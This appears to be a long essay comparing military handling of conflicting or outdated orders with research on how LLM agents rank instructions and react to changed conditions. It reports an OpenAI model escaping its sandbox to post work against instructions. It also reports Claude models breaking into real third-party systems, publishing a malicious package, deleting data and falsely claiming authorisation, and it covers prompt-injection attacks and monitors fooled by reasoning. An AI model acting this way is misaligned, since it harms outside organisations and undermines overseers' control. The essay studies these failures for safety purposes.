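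An agent that asks better questions can ask fewer of them without doing worse. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask about incomplete reports of software faults. The training rewarded questions about information that affected success and that a user could plausibly provide. A coding agent using the small model's questions fixed 36.8% of the faults, which matched its result with GPT-5's questions. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Asking more questions often did not improve results, and irrelevant or unusable answers sometimes made them worse. At Arden, the colonel can tell the agent whether the convoy includes heavy trucks, but the agent should ask an engineer how much weight the cracked span will bear.

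### What obliging users leave untested

The simulated users in these experiments replied whenever an agent asked, so q in the calculation was always 1. In LHAW they could sometimes say they didn't know, and in HiL-Bench they rejected irrelevant questions, but every question reached them. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification on an incomplete task revealed the full original goal, however poor the question.

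The results therefore don't show whether agents ask less over a failing radio, or what they do while they wait for a reply. They also don't show whether an agent would notice an answer as unhelpful as Nolan's at Balaclava, or would ask again when circumstances changed, as Troubridge needed to do. A forged reply from an enemy would be even harder to handle. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) comes closer to these conditions by testing agents with users who miscommunicate or change what they want.

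Researchers could test the effect of lost messages by having the harness discard a known share of replies and telling the agent the share. If the agent has an 80% chance of being right without asking, and each question carries a penalty of 5, a good agent should stop asking once fewer than a quarter of replies get through when a mistake would lose 100, or fewer than one in 40 when it would lose 1,000.

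## Conflicting orders from different levels of command

Asking a question can clear up a vague order, but two clear orders can still contradict each other. If the colonel has told the agent at Arden to keep the bridge open and brigade headquarters tells it to close the bridge, the agent may interpret both orders correctly and still be unable to determine which to carry out. Officers have rules for resolving such conflicts. Language models are also trained to follow a rule, but developers designed it mainly to stop attackers.

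### How armed forces settle conflicts

Armed forces try to prevent conflicting orders by giving each person one immediate superior, a principle called unity of command. The *QR&O*, the standing regulations of the Canadian forces, make an officer responsible to that superior for performing his duties. A brigade commander who wants something from a company therefore normally tells the battalion, which changes its own orders to fit.

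Conflicts still arise, for instance when a senior officer on the spot needs a unit that someone else has already given a task. US Navy Regulations, which the U.S. Marine Corps publishes, tell an officer who receives a contradictory order to do the following:

1. Show the earlier order to the superior who gave the later one, unless instructed not to, and explain the facts in writing.
2. If that superior still insists, obey the later order.
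3. Report what happened to the superior who gave the earlier order.

An officer who makes a subordinate act against the orders of their common superior must also tell that superior immediately and show that the public interest required it. The common superior should therefore hear about the change from both the officer and the subordinate.

Under this procedure, the later order prevails regardless of the two superiors' ranks, but only after the person who gave it has learned of the earlier order and can weigh both. The courts take a similar view. *United States v. Hill*, a military appeal, quotes a 1969 ruling that prosecutors can't charge a subordinate with disobedience for choosing one of two orders when he could not obey both. The judges found no such impossibility in Hill's case, and added that there would have been no conflict if he had told the masters-at-arms, who act as naval police,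 about the situation before a roll call.

An officer who can't reach either superior has to decide based on their intent. A company's written orders commonly include the intent of the commander two levels up, so the captain at Arden would know both the battalion's and the brigade's aims. If the two orders conflict, he can judge which better serves the brigade's purpose.

Some orders limit what any local commander may require. Rules of engagement set out when troops may use force. A local commander can usually make them stricter but needs permission from above to relax them. Under *MCM Article 92*, the part of the US Manual for Courts-Martial on failure to obey orders, a general order is unlawful if it contradicts the Constitution, US law or lawful orders from above, or if the person who issued it lacked the authority to do so. General orders also stay in effect after a change of commander,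 until they expire or someone cancels them.

Finally, a service member must refuse an order that any ordinary person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Lieutenant William Calley told a US court martial that he had been ordered to kill the villagers at My Lai in 1968, and the court convicted him anyway. This exception is narrow, because US military law otherwise presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier's private conscience doesn't excuse disobeying a lawful one. An agent held to an officer's standard would therefore not refuse an order just because it judged the order unwise.

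### The signal at Copenhagen

On 2 April 1801 a British fleet attacked a line of Danish ships and batteries off Copenhagen. Admiral Sir Hyde Parker was in command but stayed some miles away with part of the fleet, while Nelson, his second-in-command, led the attack. Early in the afternoon, with the Danes still firing hard and several British ships aground, Parker hoisted signal 39, the order to break off the action. Nelson had it acknowledged but kept his own signal for close action flying and fought on. Colonel William Stewart, who was with him, later described Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye and saying that he really did not see the signal, though some historians doubt this story. Danish resistance weakened soon afterward, and Nelson obtained a truce.

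Whether Nelson disobeyed depends on whether the signal left him a choice. Alexander Scott, the chaplain on Parker's flagship, recalled that Parker and Nelson had agreed beforehand that such a signal would permit Nelson to withdraw if he thought fit. In Robert Southey's 1813 biography, Parker reasons that Nelson would ignore the signal if he was winning, and that it would protect Nelson from blame if he had to retreat.

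There is also good evidence that the signal was an ordinary order. The signal book gave number 39 no optional meaning, and Parker addressed it to every ship. Nelson reportedly said after the battle that he had fought contrary to orders and might be hanged. Captain Edward Riou, who commanded a group of frigates, took the signal as an order and withdrew. Danish fire killed him as his ship turned away. If Parker and Nelson had a private understanding, Riou evidently did not know about it.

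The case is hard because every simple rule favours withdrawal. Parker was senior, and his order was later and came through the proper channel. The reasons to continue were not in the signal: Parker could see little of the battle, and a retreat would have taken damaged ships through shallow water past a strong Danish battery. An agent in Nelson's place would need those facts, and a record of any agreement with Parker, to judge whether continuing was within its orders.

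### How developers train a ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) because they wanted to stop prompt injection and similar attacks. The hierarchy is a ranking that a model is trained to use when instructions conflict. The system message, which contains the application developer's general rules, ranks first, followed by the user's message and then anything a tool returns, such as a web page.

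"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes how researchers trained a model to handle instructions from different levels. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They also trained it to ignore every instruction found in a web page or tool result. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way became 63% better at keeping its system message secret, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests.

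OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the resulting rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses. Take the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the responses that would satisfy role *i*. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

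The model applies each role's instructions in order of authority, narrowing the set of acceptable responses each time, and ignores any instruction that would leave none. If the system message requires a report in English and the user wants it under 50 words, the model writes a short report in English. If the user asks for French instead, the model still writes in English.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN, while another model kept rewriting the lower-ranking message to find wording that made GPT-5-Mini break the rule. The model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user instructions but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer instructions. The second kind of conflict is arguably closer to one between a brigade and a battalion,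 because both sides normally have a right to give instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority and gives tool outputs no authority by default. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and notes that no published method had used more than three or four.

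Such training rewards a model for choosing between instructions by where they appear. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) is an especially clear example. It puts one text-processing instruction in the system message and another in the user's, then swaps them to make a second training example. The correct answer changes, although the wording of the instructions stays the same.

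### Do models follow the ranking?

Models did poorly in early tests of conflicting instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models from 2024 a set of 100 writing tasks with incompatible rules about format. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. The models usually followed either kind of rule on its own, but when two rules conflicted, they followed the higher-ranking one in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases. They also favoured some formats, such as lowercase over capitals, and this could outweigh the ranking. Labelling the two rules and stating which took priority raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 42.7% to 80.7%. *IHEval* (2025), which covers nine tasks, also found that models had difficulty recognising which instruction had priority.

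Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system message over a conflicting user in 84.6% of cases, and the user over text planted in a tool's output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models that handled one kind of conflict well did not always handle the other well. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on system-user conflicts but 61.2% on user-tool conflicts, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%.

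A perfect score at ignoring instructions in tool outputs is desirable if an enemy planted them. It would be a problem at Arden if the agent also read brigade's messages through a tool, because the model would have learned to ignore instructions that arrive that way, including genuine ones.

### Two orders for one bridge

At 2200 the colonel orders the agent to hold Arden bridge until 0600 so that the relief convoy, due at 0530, can cross. At 0400 brigade headquarters contacts the agent directly: "Prepare Arden bridge for demolition. Close it to traffic at 0500."

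A captain would first notice that the orders are partly compatible. Engineers can place the charges while the road stays open, so the orders conflict only between 0500 and 0600, when the convoy is due to cross. He would tell brigade about the colonel's order and the convoy. Brigade may have forgotten the convoy, or it may know that enemy tanks are an hour away. If it insists, the captain closes the bridge and tells the colonel at once, so someone can stop the convoy or find it another route.

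If the captain can't reach anyone, the brigade's intent matters more. If the brigade's main purpose is to supply troops on the far bank, closing the bridge early could defeat that purpose, but if it is to keep the enemy from crossing, stopping the enemy takes priority over the convoy. Either way, demolition is the one step he can't reverse, so a lack of information is a reason to delay it.

What an agent does may depend on how an engineer connected the radio to the model:

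| How the orders reach the model | What a ranking by message type implies |
|---|---|
| The colonel's in a user message, brigade's through a message tool | Ignore brigade |
| The colonel's in the system message, brigade's in a user message | Follow the colonel |
| Both in user messages | Treat them as equals and follow the later one, from brigade |
| Both through a message tool | Give neither order any authority |

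The same two commanders send identically worded orders in every row. The third arrangement gives the same result as the naval procedure does when brigade insists, but the model doesn't tell brigade about the convoy or tell the colonel about the closure.

Military authority depends on who gives an order, what it concerns and when it applies. A transport officer at brigade might have the right to change the convoy's route but not to move the bridge guard. If the company passes to another battalion at 0500, its old battalion commander loses the right to give it new orders, even though his messages look the same as before. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues similarly that, with software agents, someone who may direct a task does not necessarily have the right to change or cancel it, and that the latest instruction does not automatically take precedence.

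The paper also describes a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. A long-running model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it found an instruction in a public code repository to submit work there instead. After about an hour, it discovered a flaw in the software confining it and submitted the work to the repository. The repository's owners could reasonably set rules for code contributors, but they had no authority over where OpenAI's model sent its results.

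### Giving each order its own rank

The harness could handle some of this by working out each sender's authority and attaching a rank to every order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can use such ranks. They numbered the instructions within a single message and told the model that, when instructions conflicted, it should follow the one with the lowest number, or the later one if two shared a number. The 853 tasks had up to 12 levels. In the coding half, the model had to write a working program while following the highest-ranking instruction on things like indentation and naming.

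Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 models, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33.2%. These scores understate how well the models handle a single conflict, because one mistake fails the whole task, as in HiL-Bench. The coding tasks averaged six winning style instructions, while the conflict at Arden involves two orders. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

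The models' sensitivity to how the ranks were written is more worrying. In another format, orders with higher numbers took priority. When Zhang and colleagues changed those numbers slightly without changing their order, GPT-5.4's result changed between pass and fail on 16.4% of the coding tasks. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but a commander would want the same decision whether the harness ranked brigade at 91 or 93.

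Accuracy also fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model, as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12. The number of conflicts rose too, from none to as many as 11, so the extra levels may not have caused the whole drop. A company seldom has orders from 12 levels of command, but it may well have standing procedures, rules of engagement and orders from several headquarters.

Even a model that used the ranks perfectly would depend on the harness to assign them correctly. Zhang and colleagues supplied the ranks at random and did not test how to derive them. A harness could easily look up a sender's position, but deciding whether an order about demolition charges overrides one about a convoy requires some understanding of both orders. The harness would also have to verify the sender. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes ChatInject, an attack that forges the markers separating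 message types so that text from a tool appears to have higher authority. An enemy who could forge a brigade commander's rank would gain more than one who could only plant an ordinary message.

### A checkpoint with four gates

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment to test what happens when a request contradicts a standing rule. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* describes their simulation of a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. They ran four small models on an ordinary workstation, such as a unit might use without a connection to a data centre. For each command, the software retrieved the three most similar rules from a list and gave them to the model along with the position of each device. The model then proposed actions, and a second copy checked them.

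One of the ten commands was "send all assets to the east gate immediately". A standing rule required at least one device at every gate. Some models moved several devices to the east gate and left other gates unguarded, while others kept every gate covered by changing or rejecting the command.

Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten commands, while LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight under the judging model's more lenient scoring and seven when every rule had to be met. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst overall. In the category for commands that broke policy, it scored 0% and the other three models scored 100% under the lenient scoring. But that category must have contained only one command, because the percentages across the five categories don't otherwise fit a total of ten. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often any of these models would break a rule, and much larger models might behave differently.

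Solanki and colleagues also assumed that the rule should always take precedence over the command. In a real unit, that depends on who made the rule. If the officer who sent the command had also written the rule, he might have meant to suspend it because an attack on the east gate had begun. If a higher headquarters had written it, he might not have had the authority to suspend it. A sergeant could ask the officer, "That leaves three gates empty. Do you want that?" The models could not ask and wait for an answer, because they had to reply in a fixed format listing devices, commands and a short reason.

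### Reporting the conflict or silently choosing

At Arden, the agent could do more harm by not reporting which order it followed than by following the wrong one. If it follows the colonel without telling anyone, brigade will believe the bridge is closed and may have the charges fired while trucks are crossing. If it follows brigade without telling anyone, the convoy will drive up to a closed bridge with an enemy behind it.

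Training may encourage this silence. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. This makes sense when an attacker wrote the instruction, but an officer who treated a commander's order that way would be failing in his duty to report. The sender at least learns from a refusal that something is wrong, but Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to refuse only when it could not ignore the instruction.

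Geng and colleagues counted how often models openly acknowledged a conflict by pointing it out, asking about it or explaining their choice. Rates ranged from 0.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Acknowledging the conflict did not reliably lead to the right choice. When Llama 70B acknowledged a conflict, it followed the lower-ranking rule more often than the higher-ranking one. GPT-4o almost never followed the lower-ranking rule when it acknowledged a conflict, but about half the time it satisfied neither rule.

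These were 2024 models facing trivial conflicts about format, and the newer tests don't give an up-to-date figure. They mainly score whether a model followed the higher-ranking instruction, so an agent can pass without reporting the conflict. McCauley and colleagues came closest to testing for a report when they told models to keep a rule and to give a set refusal if a user asked them to break it. Average success was 93.2% when models only had to keep a strongly worded rule, and 85.0% when they also had to give the refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Some of these models may have kept the rule but failed to refuse in the prescribed way. An agent that did the same at Arden could leave brigade waiting for a bridge to close.

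A better test could score agents against the naval procedure. Researchers could give an agent two conflicting orders and a way to reach both senders, then check whether it tells the later sender about the earlier order, obeys if that sender insists, and reports back to the first sender. Some runs should contain orders that only appear to conflict, so that an agent can't score well by reporting a conflict every time.

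Engineers can also reduce the danger without relying on the model. The harness could send a copy of each new order to any commander whose earlier order is still in force. The colonel would then learn at 0400 that brigade wanted the bridge closed, even if the agent never mentioned it, and would have an hour and a half to warn the convoy.

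## Orders whose reasons no longer hold

When brigade orders the bridge at Arden closed, the agent at least learns that something has changed. Often the situation changes and nobody sends a new order. If the convoy takes another road or a shell destroys the bridge, the agent still has last night's instruction to hold the bridge until 0600.

An order combines a task, a purpose and conditions the commander took for granted. At Arden, the task is to hold the bridge and the purpose is to get the convoy across. The colonel also assumed that the convoy would come by this road, that the bridge would stay up, that guarding it would help, and that there was no better place to cross. Commanders seldom write such conditions down. According to US Army doctrine, most plans change rapidly once an operation starts, so an agent will often follow an order after one of its conditions has failed.

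### Four kinds of change

The Army's tests for disciplined initiative suggest these responses:

| What has changed | Example at Arden | With a working radio | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is already achieved | The convoy took another route and has crossed upstream | Report it and ask for a new task | Stay until 0600, unless the higher commander's intent clearly needs the company elsewhere |
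| The task is impossible | The bridge falls, but a ford is open | Report at once and recommend the ford | Check that trucks can use the ford, guard it and send someone to meet the convoy |
| The task harms the purpose | The guards' vehicles show enemy gunners where the convoy will cross | Recommend moving out of sight | Move to cover from which the company can still control the bridge |
| A better way has appeared | A patrol finds a second bridge, hidden from the enemy | Recommend it, but keep holding the first | Keep holding the first and try to tell the convoy about the second |

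When the company is out of contact, it has the most freedom if the bridge has fallen, because it can no longer follow the order. It has much less if it finds a better bridge, because the original order still works and other units have planned around it. If the company moves to the better bridge and the convoy's commander doesn't hear about it, the trucks will arrive at an unguarded crossing.

An early success is also easy to misjudge. The colonel gave one reason for holding the bridge but may have had others, such as bringing wounded soldiers back across it. Staying until 0600 does little harm if nobody needs the company elsewhere.

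But the company first has to notice the change. General Townsend said in the U.S. Army's 2019 article that the Army needed leaders who "recognize when their plan is failing or when the enemy has presented an opportunity". A subordinate can fail to notice the change, notice it and carry on anyway, or change course without the authority to do so. The first two failures look the same from outside, because in both the company is still guarding a bridge that no longer matters.

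### Grouchy and the sound of the guns

On 16 June 1815, Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Ligny, in what is now Belgium. The next day he sent Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy after it with about 33,000 men, and himself turned against the Duke of Wellington's army. Napoleon ordered Grouchy in writing to go to Gembloux, pursue the Prussians and find out whether they meant to separate from Wellington or join him for another battle.

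Grouchy understood the purpose. He wrote to Napoleon that night that if most of the Prussians were heading for Wavre, he would follow them to keep them away from Wellington. Around noon on 18 June, he heard heavy gunfire from the direction of Waterloo. General Étienne Gérard, one of his corps commanders, urged him to march toward it. Grouchy refused and continued to Wavre, where he fought one Prussian corps while much of the Prussian army reached Waterloo and helped Wellington win.

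Grouchy's task was to follow the Prussians to keep them from joining Wellington. This could work only if they were retreating away from Wellington. Once they turned west toward him, Grouchy was behind them, and following them no longer served its purpose.

But Grouchy had good reasons to read his orders as he did. Napoleon had told him that he would attack Wellington if Wellington stood and fought, so the gunfire didn't show that anything had gone wrong. Grouchy argued that if Napoleon had wanted these troops in the battle, he would not have sent them away. In a letter written at 10 that morning, which reached Grouchy at about 4 p.m., headquarters again directed him to Wavre but also told him to move closer to the main army. A clear summons came later still, too late for him to reach the battle in time. If he had marched at noon, he would have had to cover about 20 kilometres of muddy lanes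 and cross a river, and he might not have arrived before dark.

Grouchy also served a commander who kept the main decisions for himself, and no rule obliged a French marshal in 1815 to do whatever he personally thought the situation required. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) describes how *Auftragstaktik* placed that duty on German officers.

The stronger criticism of Grouchy concerns the hours before noon. His order told him to find out whether the Prussians meant to join Wellington, and his critics say he mainly failed to notice that they were doing so, because he scouted too little to the west. Gérard also offered to march to the guns with only his own corps, leaving the rest to continue the pursuit, and Grouchy refused. A tester who uses this case should therefore first score whether a model looks for the Prussians, and then where it marches.

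### Changes nobody announces

Language-model agents often miss a change unless someone shows it to them. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, had agents book clinic appointments in simulated office software. After an agent had seen where a session would take place, the software moved the session without notifying the agent, which could still have rechecked the record. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of the 16 tasks. It succeeded on 2 when the confirmation page included a reminder to check and a link to the record, and on 15 when the page showed the new location.

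In a second test, agents approved insurance claims, and the policy's payment limit changed before they decided. Opus 5 succeeded on all ten tasks without help. The instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted it to check. The clinic instructions contained no such phrase. Even with that wording, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on only one task in ten, or nine when the software showed it the current policy again. The two tests also differ in other ways, so they don't prove that the phrase caused the difference in results. A colonel could easily try similar wording in an order, such as "so that the relief convoy, if it is still coming by this road, can cross".

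Other agents also failed to update their picture of a situation. *AdaExploreBench (2026)* had agents work out how a simulated environment behaved, then changed the environment. In 36.3% of the episodes that could show the problem, the agents gave the same assessment before and after the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage? (2026)* explains that one missed change can cause a series of mistakes, because the agent bases each later action on a false picture. An agent that missed the fall of the bridge might tell the convoy to keep coming and turn down the engineers' offer to mark the ford.

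An agent may also overlook that a task was impossible from the start. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, asked three models whether an underwater vehicle could carry out a mission. It had to map a structure and find and test its anodes, the metal parts that protect it from corrosion. One version of the vehicle had no manipulator arm, so it could do the mapping but not the testing. These are the numbers of correct judgements in five runs, with and without a list of the capabilities that each job required:

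| Model | No arm, without list | No arm, with list | Fully equipped, without list | Fully equipped, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Without the list, all three models tended to rate the vehicle without an arm as fully capable. When they did rate it as capable of only part of the mission, they named the wrong missing component. The list improved their ratings of that vehicle but made two of the models less likely to rate the fully equipped one as fully capable.

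Five runs are very few, and the models were older open ones running on a laptop. They also gave their judgements before the mission began, so the study doesn't show what they would do if the arm broke halfway through. It does suggest that an agent needs to know both what its task is and what the task requires.

### Changes in the middle of a task

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change disrupts work that an agent could otherwise have finished. They let a coding agent start a task, saved everything partway through, and continued from there twice. Nothing changed in the first continuation, but in the second a colleague edited the code, a tool stopped working as before, the goal changed, or something similar happened. The agent could always discover the change and still finish.

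All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.4% to 24.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 62.0% to 18.3%. When the change affected a tool or session, or made earlier evidence out of date, no system succeeded in both continuations. The systems did better with some other changes; Fable 5.1, for example, scored 60.8% when a user had edited the code.

Part of the fall comes from stricter marking. After a change, an agent had to pass extra checks, which in some cases included whether it had looked at the current state again. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but failed partly because it had not consulted the updated source after its last edit. A commander might want that standard, since an agent that reports the bridge intact without looking would be right only by luck. In another run, the agent passed all 39 original tests even though it had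 removed a feature that a colleague had just added. An agent at Arden could similarly clear away a barrier that engineers had put up after the colonel gave the order.

With five of the systems, Huang and colleagues first notified the agent of the change, then also gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally also deleted the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the main score by 6 to 9 percentage points, but it never exceeded 17.5%. Deleting the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. The agents' earlier work seems to have kept them on the old course even after they had the new facts.

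Agents can do much better when a user tells them what has changed. Zou, Miao and colleagues interrupted agents partway through tasks on simulated websites (*When Users Change Their Mind*, 2026). When the user corrected a mistake in the original request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half the tasks within about 15 more actions. Without the correction, most models completed almost none. This comparison doesn't show how much worse agents did because the correction came late, since the agents that weren't corrected never learned what the user wanted.

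Agents may also find a better way and fail to use it. *Experience Rot (2026)* cites an experiment in which agents rarely acted on useful information they found while working. Their success rate rose from 55.9% to 76.3% when the researchers put the same information in the task instructions. An agent on patrol might therefore record the ford on its map and never mention it to the colonel.

Researchers could test for this at Arden with a method from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026). They would find an assumption that successful runs rely on, break only that assumption, and keep the same standard for success. If success means getting the convoy across, they could remove the bridge and leave the ford.

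### Four incidents at Anthropic

Some agents carry on even when they have evidence of a change. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the organisations had not detected the break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

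All four incidents took place in exercises that an outside company had built. The model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. They did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. In effect, each order was based on the false assumption that everything the model could reach belonged to the exercise.

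Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies checking new packages. The model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its live database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Fresh copies of the model, when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

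Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record, with altered evidence. When it saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. It still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs, which makes this the clearest case of a model noticing such signs and continuing anyway. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

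In another exercise, an internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. The model went looking for the target and reached the internet. It tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, which it mistook for another competitor's target. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, because in reruns from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

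An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its task impossible by accidentally cutting off its target. It recognised this and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. It also searched for other ways to finish and broke into a third party's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company was taking part. In the most aggressive of four similar runs, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account. Anthropic later asked it, at points during the attack, whether it had authorisation. It answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. In reruns, evidence that the company was real made no difference, but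 a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%.

The last three models changed their plans without authority. Two did so after their original task became impossible, but Opus 4.7 had only failed to find the answer on its assigned target. A captain would make the same mistake if he lost the bridge at Arden and then seized a crossing in another company's area, assuming it must be his to use.

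In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they acted recklessly. Its experiments support this, although they rely on edited records and on other models to classify the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and it has given METR access for an independent investigation. The incidents appear to be rare, since a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the search did not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

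### Giving an agent a way to stop

The research model behaved very differently when Anthropic reran it with instructions that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. After finding its target gone, it stopped within four turns every time. Further into the run, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

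Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A limit in the colonel's order at 2200 may therefore have little influence on an agent that has been working all night. The harness could repeat the limit before any action that is hard to undo.

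Training can also help. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure, but released another version because employees found it more usable. The released version was trained without those tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the figures may not predict what they would do on real systems.

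A commander can't rely on the agent's own explanations to reveal the problem. When one of Anthropic's language-model monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about half when it could see only the messages, actions and results. The colonel should therefore ask for the camera picture of the bridge as well as the agent's report.

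Stopping was the right response in these exercises because nobody needed the hidden information. At Arden, an agent that stops when the bridge falls leaves a convoy driving toward a gap in the road. The agent needs a way to report that it can't hold the bridge, and the colonel must tell it beforehand whether it may guard the ford if nobody answers.

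## Putting intent into a form that can be checked

The colonel and the agent can settle the question of the ford before dark only if the colonel can see how the agent has interpreted the order. Armies have long required subordinates to show how they understand an order before they act on it. Engineers have tried to do the same with machines by turning orders into forms that a program can process.

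### What each human check catches

Western armies commonly write full orders under five headings: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The format mainly helps people catch omissions, because an empty heading is easy to notice. The one-sentence order at Arden covers little more than the mission. A colonel who had to write something under "command and signal" might realise that nobody had told the agent how to reach the convoy.

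The other checks depend on the receiver. A readback confirms only the wording. In a confirmation brief, immediately after receiving the order, the subordinate explains the commander's intent, his own task and purpose, and how his mission relates to those of other units. He gives a backbrief once he has a plan. (Older US Army guidance used "backbrief" for both briefs.)

| Check | Mistake at Arden it would catch | Mistake it could miss |
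|---|---|---|
| Five-paragraph order | The order gives no radio channel for the convoy | The channel is out of date |
| Readback | The agent heard "0900" instead of "0600" | The agent has the wrong bridge in mind |
| Confirmation brief | The agent thinks the aim is to deny the bridge to the enemy | The agent's plan won't work |
| Backbrief | The agent plans to leave at 0600 even if the convoy is late | The barricade is too heavy to move quickly |

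A confirmation brief can also expose the commander's mistakes. The commanding officer in Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* uses the brief to find gaps in the plan and places where his subordinates' plans differ from his. If the agent reports that it doesn't know how heavy the trucks are, the colonel's order has a gap.

A readback is least useful when the subordinate is a language model, because the model can perfectly copy a typed order about a bridge without working out which bridge is meant. Readbacks are still useful for spoken orders, where they can reveal a number that speech recognition got wrong.

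Backbriefs have limits among people too. The company commanders in Shattuck's study all gave one, but it covered only the plan. When something outside the plan happened, they often misjudged their superior's intent. A colonel could therefore add a question about one surprise, such as a late convoy. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an older US Army manual, warns that backbriefs reveal fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal. A company needs hours to rehearse, but an agent could run through its plan in a simulator many times in an evening.

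### Orders with a grammar

A battle management language is a formal language for orders and reports. Part of the demand for one came from training exercises where commanders directed simulated units through their real message systems. Programs could process the coded fields in the messages, but staffs wrote the commander's intent and priorities as free text.

The developers of one such standard, the Coalition Battle Management Language, planned it in three stages. They would first build a data model of the things an order can mention, then a grammar for combining them, and finally a shared set of definitions so that different systems would use each term in the same way. The grammar fixes which parts an order must contain. A simplified rule might be:

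order → task + sender + receiver + object + place + time + purpose

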